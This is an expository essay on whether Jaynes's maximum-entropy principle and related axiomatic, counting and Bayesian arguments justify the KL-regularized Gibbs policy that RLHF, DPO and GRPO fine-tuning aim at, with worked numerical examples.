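# Is Maximum Entropy Subject to Reward Constraints a Justified Target for Aligned Policies?

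## Maximum entropy and the policies that fine-tuning aims at

The maximum entropy principle, which the American physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, is a rule for assigning probabilities when the available information does not settle them. It selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with that information. In fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model already trained on a large body of text to make its responses more helpful, more accurate or safer. One common method rewards good responses and penalizes departures from the original model. Its ideal result has the same mathematical form as Jaynes's solution, which raises the question of whether his reasons for the rule are also reasons to want such a model.

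### Entropy and Jaynes's die

The entropy of a distribution p over a finite list of possibilities y is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

Entropy is zero when one possibility has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log k, when all k possibilities are equally likely. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Jaynes took entropy to measure the uncertainty that a distribution expresses. On that reading, anyone who adopts a distribution with less than the maximum entropy the information allows has added an assumption that the information does not support.

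Jaynes's best-known illustration of maximum entropy comes from his 1962 lectures at Brandeis University, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces its wording. Someone has tossed a die many times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. The six probabilities must sum to 1 and give a mean of 4.5, which is two equations for six unknowns, so infinitely many distributions qualify. One of them gives four and five spots a probability of 1/2 each and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. It also gives a six zero probability, but an average of 4.5 is no evidence that a six will never come up.

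The distribution with the highest entropy gives the faces from one to six the probabilities .054, .079, .114, .165, .240 and .347. Its entropy is 1.61 nats, not far below the 1.79 of a fair die. Each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer, so the probabilities grow exponentially with the number of spots. This exponential form comes from the maximization and was not assumed in the problem, as the derivation below shows.

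Plain entropy treats all the possibilities alike until the data speak against it. Often there is a better starting point than that, some distribution q that already makes certain outcomes more likely than others. The natural measure of departure from q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under p of the log ratio of the two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that q rules out. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ. If q is uniform over k outcomes, KL(p‖q) equals log k − H(p), so minimizing it is the same as maximizing the entropy H(p). The reference measure is the weighting q relative to which one measures entropy.

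### Reward with a penalty for drift

A policy is a probability distribution over responses or actions, given a prompt or a state. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt x, it produces a response y by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the token probabilities.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y). This training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) describe in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference d between their rewards,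 and is given by the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−d)). A response with one more unit of reward is preferred in about 73% of comparisons.

Developers then train the policy to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where the expectation runs over the policy's own responses. The reference policy π_ref is the model from which this stage starts, usually one that has already learned to imitate good answers. The coefficient β, the temperature, sets the price of departing from it, so a small β means strong optimization of reward. Why pay a price at all? The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason: a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

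Another tradition in reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus to the reward and maximizes E[r] + βH(π). This is the KL-regularized objective with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant.

### Deriving the Gibbs policy

The prompt stays fixed in what follows, so it can drop out of the notation. Suppose that a developer demands an expected reward of ρ and, among the policies that deliver it, wants the one closest to π_ref. This is the constraint form of the problem, and it is Jaynes's problem with reward in the place of spots. Attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to the reward constraint and another, μ, to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1:

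L = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − λ(Σ π(y) r(y) − ρ) − μ(Σ π(y) − 1).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1 − λ r(y) − μ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)), times a factor exp(μ − 1) that is the same for every response. Since the probabilities sum to 1, that factor must be 1/Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)). The requirement that the expected reward equal ρ then determines λ. The die example is the case with six faces, a uniform reference and r(y) equal to the number of spots, and its λ is about 0.37, the logarithm of 1.45. The exponential appears because the derivative of the entropy term contains a logarithm, which has to be inverted to solve for π(y).

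In the penalty form the developer fixes β and accepts whatever reward results. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, goes through the calculation, which differs from the one above only in where the constants stand. Its solution is the Gibbs policy,

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

So the two forms give the same family of policies, with λ = 1/β. This follows without solving either problem, because dividing the penalized objective by −β gives KL(π‖π_ref) − E[r]/β, which is the Lagrangian of the constraint form up to terms that do not affect the solution.

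Setting a derivative to zero does not by itself show that the result is the best policy. An identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states in its appendix settles the matter. For any policy π,

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β).

The term β log Z is constant and a divergence is never negative, so the left side is largest only when π equals π_β. Any other policy falls short by β times its divergence from π_β. Maximizing penalized reward is therefore equivalent to approaching a fixed target distribution, although nobody computes that distribution explicitly, because computing Z would require summing over every possible response.

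Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives both forms from one line of algebra without multipliers, and also shows that log Z is a convex function of λ. The slope of log Z is the expected reward, so the expected reward rises as β falls. With finitely many responses of unequal reward, every value of ρ between the reference policy's expected reward and the maximum reward corresponds to exactly one β. If the developer requires only an expected reward of at least ρ and the reference policy already meets that requirement, the multiplier is zero and the solution is π_ref.

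### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives them probabilities of .7, .2 and .1, so its average reward is .4, but the developer requires an average of 1.

Rewards of 0 and 2 are equally far from 1, so a policy meets the requirement exactly when it gives the worst and best responses equal probability. With t = exp(1/β), the Gibbs weights are .7, .2t and .1t². The first and last are equal when t² = 7, so t is about 2.65 and β is about 1.03. Dividing the weights by their sum gives probabilities of .363, .274 and .363.

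Other policies also earn an average reward of 1. The policy that always gives the middle response has a divergence of 1.61 nats from the reference, and the one that chooses the worst or the best response with equal probability has a divergence of 0.64 nats. The Gibbs policy's divergence is 0.316 nats, only slightly below the 0.324 nats of the policy that gives each response a probability of one third.

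With a uniform reference, the constrained solution is also uniform, because one third each already meets the constraint with an expected reward of 1. λ is then zero and β is infinite. In the penalty form, switching to a uniform reference while keeping β at 1.03 gives a policy of .09, .25, .66, with an expected reward of 1.56. The two forms give the same family of policies only while the reference and the rewards stay fixed. A developer who changes either has to decide whether to hold β or the expected reward constant. How to set their values in the first place is a separate problem.

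The table shows the original reference policy at several temperatures.

| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (reference) | .700 | .200 | .100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | .640 | .223 | .136 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | .538 | .253 | .209 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 1.03 | .363 | .274 | .363 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | .092 | .193 | .715 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
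| 0.2 | .0003 | .013 | .986 | 1.99 | 2.22 |

A Gibbs policy gives positive probability to every response that its reference policy allows, including the worst one, and to no others.

### Which training methods have this target

RLHF with a KL penalty has the Gibbs policy as its optimum by construction. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model, reaches it by running the formula backwards. As Wachi and colleagues set out, solving the Gibbs formula for the reward gives

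r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The term log Z(x) is the same for any two responses to one prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so log Z(x) cancels, and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

Soft actor-critic is a 2018 algorithm that researchers use for tasks such as robot control. Its entropy bonus makes its reference distribution uniform. In a task with many steps, its exponent contains an action's long-run value, including future entropy, instead of the immediate reward. Dymetman traces the exponential form through control theory and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

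Fine-tuning can also involve constraints in Jaynes's sense, which are requirements on an average. Wachi and colleagues keep the penalized reward as the objective and require the expected value of a safety score g to be at least b. The solution is the ordinary Gibbs policy multiplied by exp(λg/β) and renormalized, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the safety constraint. In theory, a developer can therefore train for reward first and safety second, or the reverse, and get the same policy.

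Developers train reasoning models with verifiable rewards. For example, a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem and returns 1 or 0. Fan notes that the KL-penalized objective is the same here as in RLHF, except for the source of the reward. Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and scores each relative to the group. The original version includes a KL penalty toward π_ref, but some later work omits it. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for long reasoning, drops the penalty on the ground that such models have to move far from where they started. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports training a small model to plan for robots with GRPO "without a KL or an entropy term".

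Without the KL penalty, and with a reward of 1 or 0, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however it divides its probability among the correct answers. The details of training determine that division. With the penalty, the optimum is the Gibbs policy, which multiplies the probability of each correct answer by the same factor relative to the wrong ones and so keeps the ratios among correct answers as they were in π_ref. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore calls KL regularization a prerequisite for optimal policies that are not degenerate.

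Other developers keep the penalty and tune it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large Chinese open-weight model, uses a KL penalty toward π_ref and reports that its best strength varied by domain; for mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models from scratch, and its GRPO baseline penalizes divergence from a recent snapshot of the policy being trained. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when reward came only at the end of a task. Such a penalty stabilizes training but does not keep the policy near the original model. If each round reached its exact optimum and the resulting policy became the reference for the next, the exponents would add up, and ten rounds would produce the same policy as a single round at a tenth of the temperature.

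Even with a fixed π_ref, the Gibbs policy may not be the optimum of penalized training. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined how training code uses samples to estimate the policy's divergence from π_ref. Subtracting the sampled log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding the same quantity to the loss and differentiating gives a gradient that averages zero, so on average the penalty does not pull the policy toward π_ref. GRPO puts a less noisy estimator in the loss, but Shah and colleagues point out that its gradient is also biased, so training does not optimize the intended objective. When they fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, training with GRPO's method was stable, but the unbiased method of subtracting the log ratio from the reward produced better models.

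For one-token responses, the gradient of the penalty under the GRPO arrangement is that of KL(π_ref‖π), with the arguments swapped. The optimum works out to be proportional to π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)) for some constant c, instead of having the exponential form of the Gibbs policy. In the example above, with β = 1.03, the probabilities are about .33, .17 and .50 instead of .363, .274 and .363. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the estimator to remove this bias.

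As of 2026, the Gibbs policy is the exact target of DPO and standard RLHF. In reasoning training, it is one of several options, and some code that includes a KL term has a different target.

### Belief and action

The die and the three responses share a formula because they pose the same optimization problem, but a justification for using it in one case need not hold in the other. In the die problem, .347 is a degree of belief about something outside the reasoner's control. The average of 4.5 describes past tosses, and the die's bias is already fixed. By spreading probability over the six faces, the reasoner acknowledges not knowing that bias.

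Giving the worst response a probability of .363 is a decision, and about 363 of every thousand users who type that prompt will get a response worth nothing. The developer chose to require an expected reward of 1, whereas Jaynes's constraint came from an observation. It is hard to say what ignorance the policy's randomness expresses, since the example states all three rewards. A developer who trusted those numbers and cared about nothing else would have the model give the third response every time.

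Jaynes's maximum entropy principle is a rule about what to believe, but a policy's probabilities describe choices. Anyone who uses the principle to defend the Gibbs policy must therefore show either that the arguments for it also hold for choices, or that something else, such as uncertainty about the rewards, leads to the same formula.

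## Consistency axioms and counting arguments

Jaynes's case for maximum entropy depends on entropy being the right measure of how much we assume when we choose a distribution. Two other arguments are meant to avoid that premise. The first derives the maximum entropy rule from consistency requirements. The second is a counting argument that nearly all the ways the data could have come about resemble the maximum entropy distribution. Both arguments are about belief, but each has a counterpart for policies, in which π_ref replaces prior belief and the reward constraint replaces evidence.

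### Shore and Johnson's axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson listed conditions for any rule that takes a prior distribution q and some constraints and returns a new distribution p. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, restate them in terms close to these:

- Uniqueness: the rule returns a single distribution.
- Invariance: relabelling the outcomes makes no difference.
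- Subset independence: if the outcomes fall into separate groups, one may work out the conditional distribution within each group or treat all the outcomes at once, and the result is the same.
- System independence: if there are two systems, and each constraint concerns only one of them, one may treat the systems separately or jointly.

Modern versions add that without any information the rule should return the uniform distribution or, if there is a prior, the prior itself.

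The route from these conditions to the KL divergence is short, and Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, describe its stages. Subset independence implies that the quantity to minimize is a sum with one term per outcome. Invariance and the return to the prior then give it the form Σ q(y) Φ(p(y)/q(y)), where Φ is a function still to be found. System independence determines Φ. Take two systems that are independent under q, with a constraint on the average of f₁ in one and of f₂ in the other. Setting the derivative to zero for the pair gives

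Φ′(p/q) = α + λ₁ f₁(x₁) + λ₂ f₂(x₂).

If the joint answer is the product of the two separate answers, the ratio p/q on the left is a product of one factor per system, while the right side is a sum of one term per system. So Φ′ has to turn products into sums, and the logarithm is the only continuous function that does that, up to constants. Integrating gives Φ(y) = y log y plus terms that do not affect the solution, and Σ q Φ(p/q) is then KL(p‖q).

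Others have derived the same rule from different axioms. Paris and Vencovská showed in 1990 that only maximum entropy obeys certain common-sense principles of uncertain reasoning. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, recounts this result and argues that a single principle is enough. One of the 1990 principles is open-mindedness, which forbids giving zero probability to anything that the available information leaves possible.

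Open-mindedness is a good requirement for beliefs, because a reasoner who rules something out can never learn that it happened. For a policy, it means giving some probability to every response the constraints allow, including the worst. But it is not an error of reasoning to rule out an action such as poisoning a guest.

### What the axioms ask of an agent

Uniqueness also matters much less for policies than for beliefs. Two people who draw different beliefs from the same evidence have a disagreement to resolve, but two assistants can answer a question in different, equally good ways without any conflict, and a developer could be content with either. A unique target does make training easier to describe and check, but rationality does not require one.

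Invariance is easier to defend. If a developer replaces every response with a code number, trains a policy over the numbers and translates back, it would be odd for the assistant to behave differently. The KL penalty satisfies this requirement because the ratio π/π_ref is the same under any one-to-one coding. Plain entropy satisfies it for finite lists but not for continuous quantities such as a motor's torque. Jizba and Korbel point out that the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the coordinates, so relative entropy is needed there.

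Subset independence limits the side effects of changing rewards. Suppose a user asks to be entertained and the possible responses are jokes and stories. If the developer changes the reward of some jokes, the total probability of a joke may change, but the relative probabilities of the stories should not. This is attractive in fine-tuning, where developers often worry that training for one behaviour will disturb another. Choice theorists have a related condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

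The axiom is open to doubt even for beliefs. *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference* (Hunter, 2013) gives two counterexamples, one taken from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose someone learns that the physical probability of heads on the next flip of a coin is 2/3. Subset independence requires the probability that the coin came from the US mint, given that it lands heads, to stay the same. But the constraint on heads is also evidence that the coin is not an ordinary one, so that probability should fall.

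Hunter's other example concerns the reasoner's own action. A person must choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a princess, and initially thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. Growling from door 1 then raises the probability of a tiger there to .8. The axiom leaves unchanged the probability of choosing door 1 given that the tiger is behind it. If the probability of choosing door 1 was one half whether or not the tiger was there, it is still one half under the updated distribution, even though people's choices depend on where they think the tiger is.

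Hunter thinks that defenders of maximum entropy can answer both examples, but does not say how, and concludes that an axiomatic proof is only as convincing as each of its axioms. The coin example has a fairly harmless analogue for policies. If raters mark down a joke for cruelty, the developer may want fewer cruel stories as well. Subset independence prevents the target policy from generalizing from jokes to stories by itself, but the reward model can do so by giving cruel stories a lower score. The door example is a bigger problem for applying the axioms to conduct, because it shows that they can predict poorly when the uncertain event is the agent's own choice.

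Another requirement is that an update return the prior when there is no new information. Caticha and Giffin summarize their approach as "do not change your mind except when forced by new information". For policies, this would mean changing behavior only where the reward requires it. Such caution is reasonable when π_ref already behaves well. But a prior belief is supposed to reflect what the reasoner has learned, whereas the behavior of π_ref may reflect only what was common in its training text.

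### Two tasks in one response

The proof relies most on system independence, and a small example shows how this axiom affects behaviour. A model must complete two yes/no tasks in one response. Under π_ref, the four combinations of success and failure each have probability 1/4, and the reward is the number of successes.

With a KL penalty, the Gibbs policy gives the combinations weights of 1, exp(1/β), exp(1/β) and exp(2/β). Each weight is a product of one factor per task, so the tasks remain independent. Each task succeeds with probability exp(1/β)/(1 + exp(1/β)), as it would if it were the only task.

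Now replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, Σ (π − π_ref)²/π_ref, which some researchers prefer as a protection against errors in the reward. Maximizing the expected reward minus this divergence gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) [1 + (r(y) − 1)/2].

Both tasks succeed with probability .375, each mixed result has probability .25, and both tasks fail with probability .125. Each task succeeds with probability .375 + .25 = .625, the same as when the penalty is applied to a single task. If the tasks were independent, both would succeed with probability .625², or about .391. The penalty therefore makes the tasks dependent, although neither the reference nor the reward connects them.

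Other measures couple them in the opposite direction. For each of three measures, the table shows the policy closest to π_ref when each task's success rate is fixed at .625. One is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, which some GRPO code in effect uses for one-token responses.

| Measure of departure from π_ref | Both succeed | Exactly one succeeds | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | .391 | .469 | .141 |
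| Chi-squared | .375 | .500 | .125 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | .403 | .444 | .153 |

These differences are small, but they grow as optimization gets stronger. Halving the weight on the chi-squared penalty makes the three probabilities .5, .5 and 0. The model then succeeds at each task three times in four. It is certain to succeed at the second task if it failed at the first, but has only a two-in-three chance if it succeeded at the first.

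Under the chi-squared penalty, even the individual success rates change when there are many tasks. At the original weight, the solution for five or more tasks would require a negative probability of failing every task. The optimal policy instead sets that probability to zero and adjusts the rest, which lowers each task's success rate from .625 to about .612 when there are ten tasks. Under the KL penalty, each task's success rate would be the same for any number of tasks.

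A practical advantage of the KL penalty is that a developer can measure how often a model succeeds at each task separately and calculate how often it will succeed at several together, provided that the tasks are independent under π_ref and contribute separately to the reward. This matters mainly within one long response or agent run. Standard training objectives add up a separate term for each prompt, so tasks in different conversations stay uncoupled under any of these penalties.

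People often want an agent's tasks to depend on each other. For example, someone who relies on two safeguards would like the second to work precisely when the first has failed, and by that standard the chi-squared policy is the best in the table. A defender of the axiom can answer that this preference belongs in the reward. If the reward is 1 when at least one safeguard works and 0 otherwise, the Gibbs policy couples them too. On this view, dependence between actions should come from the reward or the reference, not from the penalty.

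That is a sensible default, but it assumes the penalty is neutral. A developer may have chosen a chi-squared penalty for its effect on the whole response, and may accept the slight coupling. The resulting policy is less modular than the Gibbs policy, but it is not inconsistent.

### Uffink's objection and the reply

Whether consistency requires the product form is disputed even for beliefs. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, an online version of an article from 1995, argued that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The reasonable part of the axioms also admits a wider class of rules, which maximize the Rényi entropies. For a uniform prior, these rules maximize

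(Σ p(y)^q)^(1/(1−q))

for some positive number q, which here is a parameter and not the prior. Shannon's entropy is the limit as q approaches 1. The chi-squared penalty corresponds to q = 2, because with a uniform reference minimizing the divergence is the same as minimizing the sum of squared probabilities.

Jizba and Korbel identify the gap in Shore and Johnson's proof. The system independence axiom requires that one get the same result whether one handles separate constraints on two systems separately or together. Shore and Johnson also assume that the joint distribution is a product whenever the priors and constraints are independent. But having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that there is none. To single out Shannon's entropy, one has to add the product form as a separate requirement, which Jizba and Korbel call strong system independence.

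In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025) explain when a practitioner should doubt the stronger requirement. This requirement implies that the effective number of configurations of two combined systems is the product of their separate numbers, so the number grows exponentially with size. In strongly correlated systems, including some in economics and ecology, the number may grow faster or slower than exponentially. Ferro and colleagues recommend another member of Uffink's family for such systems.

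This advice makes sense because the correlations exist whether or not anyone assumes them, and data can reveal them. In the two-task example, the choice of penalty determines whether the successes are correlated, so a developer cannot determine which penalty is right by collecting more data on the model's successes.

Caticha and Giffin accept much of the criticism and try to recover uniqueness another way. Their earlier axiom concerned systems that the reasoner *believes* to be independent, whereas the new one concerns systems *known* to be independent and restricts the search to product distributions from the start. Because the divergence no longer has to produce independence, the axiom at first rules out fewer divergences. This leaves a family of measures built on the average of (p/q)^η, with one free parameter η. The family includes all three measures in the table: KL(p‖q) is the limit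 as η approaches 0, KL(q‖p) is the limit as η approaches −1, and chi-squared is the case η = 1, up to a constant factor.

They next argue that η cannot vary from one reasoner to another, because people with the same prior and the same information should reach the same conclusion. So η must be a property of the system. But for two independent systems, say one on Earth and one in a distant galaxy, treating them jointly and separately gives the same result only if both have the same η. Any other system independent of the distant one must share that value too, which makes η a universal constant. They conclude from experiment that η = 0, because statistical mechanics rests on inference with that value and has worked for every physical, chemical and biological system near thermal equilibrium.

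The reply is ingenious, but it ultimately appeals to the success of physics instead of proving the result from consistency, and not everyone has accepted it. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) adds a different axiom, that a uniform distribution should provide no information about the parameter of the entropy. This axiom selects the Rényi form from Uffink's family but does not fix the parameter at its Shannon value.

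Even if Caticha and Giffin are right about inference, little of their reply applies to policies. Two developers with the same model and the same reward need not want the same behaviour, so the parameter can vary with the developer. The fact that gases near equilibrium follow a formula is not evidence about how an assistant should divide its probability among good and bad answers. The relevant evidence would come from comparing models trained with different penalties, and an argument based on it would be an ordinary engineering argument.

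A more general limit of this kind of proof is that none of the axioms above implies that a policy's responses will be good. Shalizi makes a similar point about inference in his notes *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006, since updated). On a first examination of Imre Csiszár's 1991 axiomatic treatment, none of the theorems seemed to him to imply that inferences that follow the axioms will be accurate or reliable.

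### Counting sequences

Jaynes had another argument, which needs no axioms about inference. Suppose that a die has been tossed 1,000 times with an average of 4.5, and we want to estimate how often each face came up, counting every sequence with this average equally. The number of sequences with face frequencies f is roughly exp(1000 H(f)), where H(f) is the entropy of f, so a small difference in entropy makes an enormous difference in the number of sequences. Frequencies close to the maximum entropy solution arise in more than 10^390 times as many ways as 500 fours and 500 fives. Jaynes's concentration theorem implies that about 95% of the sequences in this example have frequencies whose entropy is within .005 nats of the maximum.

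The Gibbs conditioning principle extends the counting argument to a reference that need not be uniform. If we draw batches of n independent responses from π_ref and keep only those with average reward ρ, the distribution of any single response in the kept batches approaches the Gibbs policy with expected reward ρ as n grows. Shalizi explains this through Sanov's theorem, by which the probability that a large sample resembles some distribution π is about exp(−n KL(π‖π_ref)). Among the distributions with expected reward ρ, the Gibbs policy has the smallest KL divergence from π_ref, so a large sample is exponentially more likely to resemble it than any of the others.

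The exponential comes from the effect of one response's reward on the total that the rest of the batch must supply. The required average is higher than π_ref usually achieves, so the other responses are unlikely to supply enough reward. Each unit of reward from the first response reduces the amount needed from the others, which multiplies the probability that they supply it by roughly the same factor, exp(λ). A response y with reward r(y) therefore appears in batches that reach the required average in proportion to π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)). Physicists use the same reasoning for a small system that shares a fixed total of energy with a large environment.

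The earlier example had three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of .7, .2 and .1. For an average of 1, the Gibbs policy gives the middle response a probability of .274. The exact probability in the successful batches depends on their size:

| Responses in the batch | Probability of the middle response | How often a batch averages exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 5 |
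| 2 | .222 | 1 in 5.6 |
| 3 | .391 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 | .288 | 1 in 160 |
| 100 | .276 | about 1 in 10^15 |

The other two responses share the remaining probability equally. The Gibbs policy is a fair approximation with ten responses and a very good one with a hundred, although π_ref would almost never produce such a batch.

The principle is mathematically sound. It shows that when a long run of samples from the original model happens to reach the required average reward, those samples are distributed approximately as the Gibbs policy. Someone who trusts the original model may find this reassuring, because the Gibbs policy produces only outputs that the original could have produced, and it departs from the original's behavior in the most probable way that reaches the required average.

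A description of what chance would produce is not a reason to imitate it. Shalizi regards maximum entropy as a shortcut for exact probability calculations in special circumstances, not as a general logic of induction. The shortcut suits a physicist, who can measure a few totals for a gas but not the state of each molecule. A data analyst usually has every observation and would need a reason to discard everything but the average. The developer is in the analyst's position, because the reward model scores each response separately.

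Selecting responses by those separate scores also takes far fewer draws. The developer would have to draw about 1,600 responses from π_ref to get a batch of ten that averages exactly 1 by chance, but only about 100 to pick out ten individual responses with a reward of 2. A developer who distrusts the reward model may have good reasons to select less strongly, but those reasons come from the distrust, not from the counting argument.

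Shalizi cites the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's complaint that the maximum entropy method uses only the average of the observations and neglects how they are distributed. The method gives the same answer for an average of 4.5 whether it comes from four tosses or four million, although four tosses provide much less evidence about the die. This objection is especially damaging for short runs, where the concentration theorem does not help because it applies to long sequences.

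For an assistant, the length of the run depends on whether one takes the operator's or the user's point of view. The operator may see the same prompt a million times. If π_ref drew those million responses and their average reward happened to be 1, their frequencies would typically be close to the Gibbs frequencies. A user who asks once receives one response, and a good answer to somebody else does not make up for a bad one. If π_ref draws a single response and its reward happens to be exactly 1, that response is the middle one. If the condition is a reward of at least 1, it is the middle one with probability 2/3 and the best one with probability 1/3. The Gibbs policy reaches a reward of 1 only on average, so this user may well get the worst response.

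## Reading the policy as a Bayesian update

A Bayesian argument also reaches the Gibbs policy, but it conditions on evidence about a single response, whereas the counting argument conditions on the average reward of a whole batch. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies this rule to fine-tuning, with π_ref as the prior over responses and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, which makes the Gibbs policy the posterior. If this reading holds, the policy can be justified by Bayes' rule, which is less disputed than maximum entropy.

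### What Korbak and colleagues infer

The mathematics is sound. The identity for penalized reward implies that training pulls the model toward the Gibbs policy, which is here the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means approximating a posterior they cannot compute with the closest distribution in a family they can handle. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof in a few lines for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through, and notes that the proof was already known.

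Korbak and colleagues use the equivalence to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without the penalty, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring text, which they call distribution collapse. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that nobody would want such a model.

They also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. One can approximate the same posterior by training, or by sampling from π_ref and discarding unacceptable responses, and a badly chosen target is a different failure from a bad approximation. This distinction is useful even if one rejects the Bayesian reading. More boldly, they conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward without the penalty degrades the model, but generative distributional control works about as well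 as penalized training. That method minimizes a divergence but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

The argument from collapse assumes that the developer wants a distribution over responses. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that there is a case for caring only about the best output in tasks such as translation. They reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor. But a developer can use a distribution to measure uncertainty without sampling the final answer from it, and the most probable output need not be the one with the highest reward. Someone who wants ten different story ideas could also reward variety directly by scoring the ten together.

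### When the exponential is a likelihood

A likelihood is the probability of an event, so it must lie between 0 and 1. In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues therefore require that the reward never be positive, and define an event whose probability given y is exp(r(y)). In their example, r(y) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the Gibbs policy is the distribution of texts from π_ref, conditional on their being inoffensive. This is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule, with a real event and a prior that predicts text.

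Other temperatures fit less well. If β is 1/2, the policy squares each probability, so a text with a .9 chance of being inoffensive gets a weight of .81, which is the right likelihood if two independent judges have both passed the text. If β is 2, the weight is the square root of the probability, and it is hard to think of an event with that likelihood.

When a reward is not a log probability, the developer can construct an event to condition on. Subtracting the maximum reward from every reward leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged and makes every exp(reward/β) at most 1. In the earlier example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1.03, these values are 1/7, .378 and 1. The developer draws a response from π_ref, tosses a coin whose probability of heads is that response's value, and keeps the response only if the coin lands heads. The kept responses follow the Gibbs policy exactly, with probabilities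 .363, .274 and .363. So a likelihood exists for any reward with an upper limit. But the coin's bias is the developer's reward in another form, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to choose that coin over another.

RLHF does provide a real event to condition on, because raters compare responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers y to a fixed response with reward r₀ is the logistic function of r(y) − r₀. If r₀ is 1, conditioning π_ref on this preference gives the three responses probabilities of .52, .28 and .20, whereas the Gibbs policy with β = 1 gives .35, .27 and .37. The logistic function approaches an exponential only when r₀ is far above every available reward. The Gibbs policy with β = 1 is therefore nearly the same as π_ref conditioned on the rare event that a rater prefers its response to a much better one.

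Fan calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood", which is more accurate than "likelihood", and calls the result a generalized Bayes posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the Bayesian reading, in which the reward is the log likelihood and the strength of the penalty determines how far the update goes. This reading suits developers who use a language model to predict what a text would look like if some condition held. It is less obvious that an assistant's behavior should be a prediction of how it would act if it succeeded.

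The difference matters for agents whose results depend partly on luck. Suppose that π_ref chooses equally often between a safe action, which always earns 1, and a gamble, which earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. Weighting each complete outcome by exp(r), with β = 1, gives the gamble a probability of 61%, because the lucky gambles gain more weight than the unlucky ones lose. But the agent cannot change the gamble's odds, so both actions still earn 1 on average, and the policy that maximizes penalized reward gambles half the time. A good outcome is evidence that the agent gambled, but it does not give the agent a reason to gamble. Penalized training and conditioning are equivalent when the model controls everything in the sequence, as when it writes a text alone.

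### Right and wrong answers

The Bayesian reading works best for a yes/no reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Gibbs policy then multiplies π_ref's odds of success by exp(1/β), and as β approaches zero, it becomes π_ref conditioned on success. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The target policy gives every text with a curse zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. This is Bayesian conditioning in the strict sense, with a likelihood of 0 for texts with a curse and 1 for the rest.

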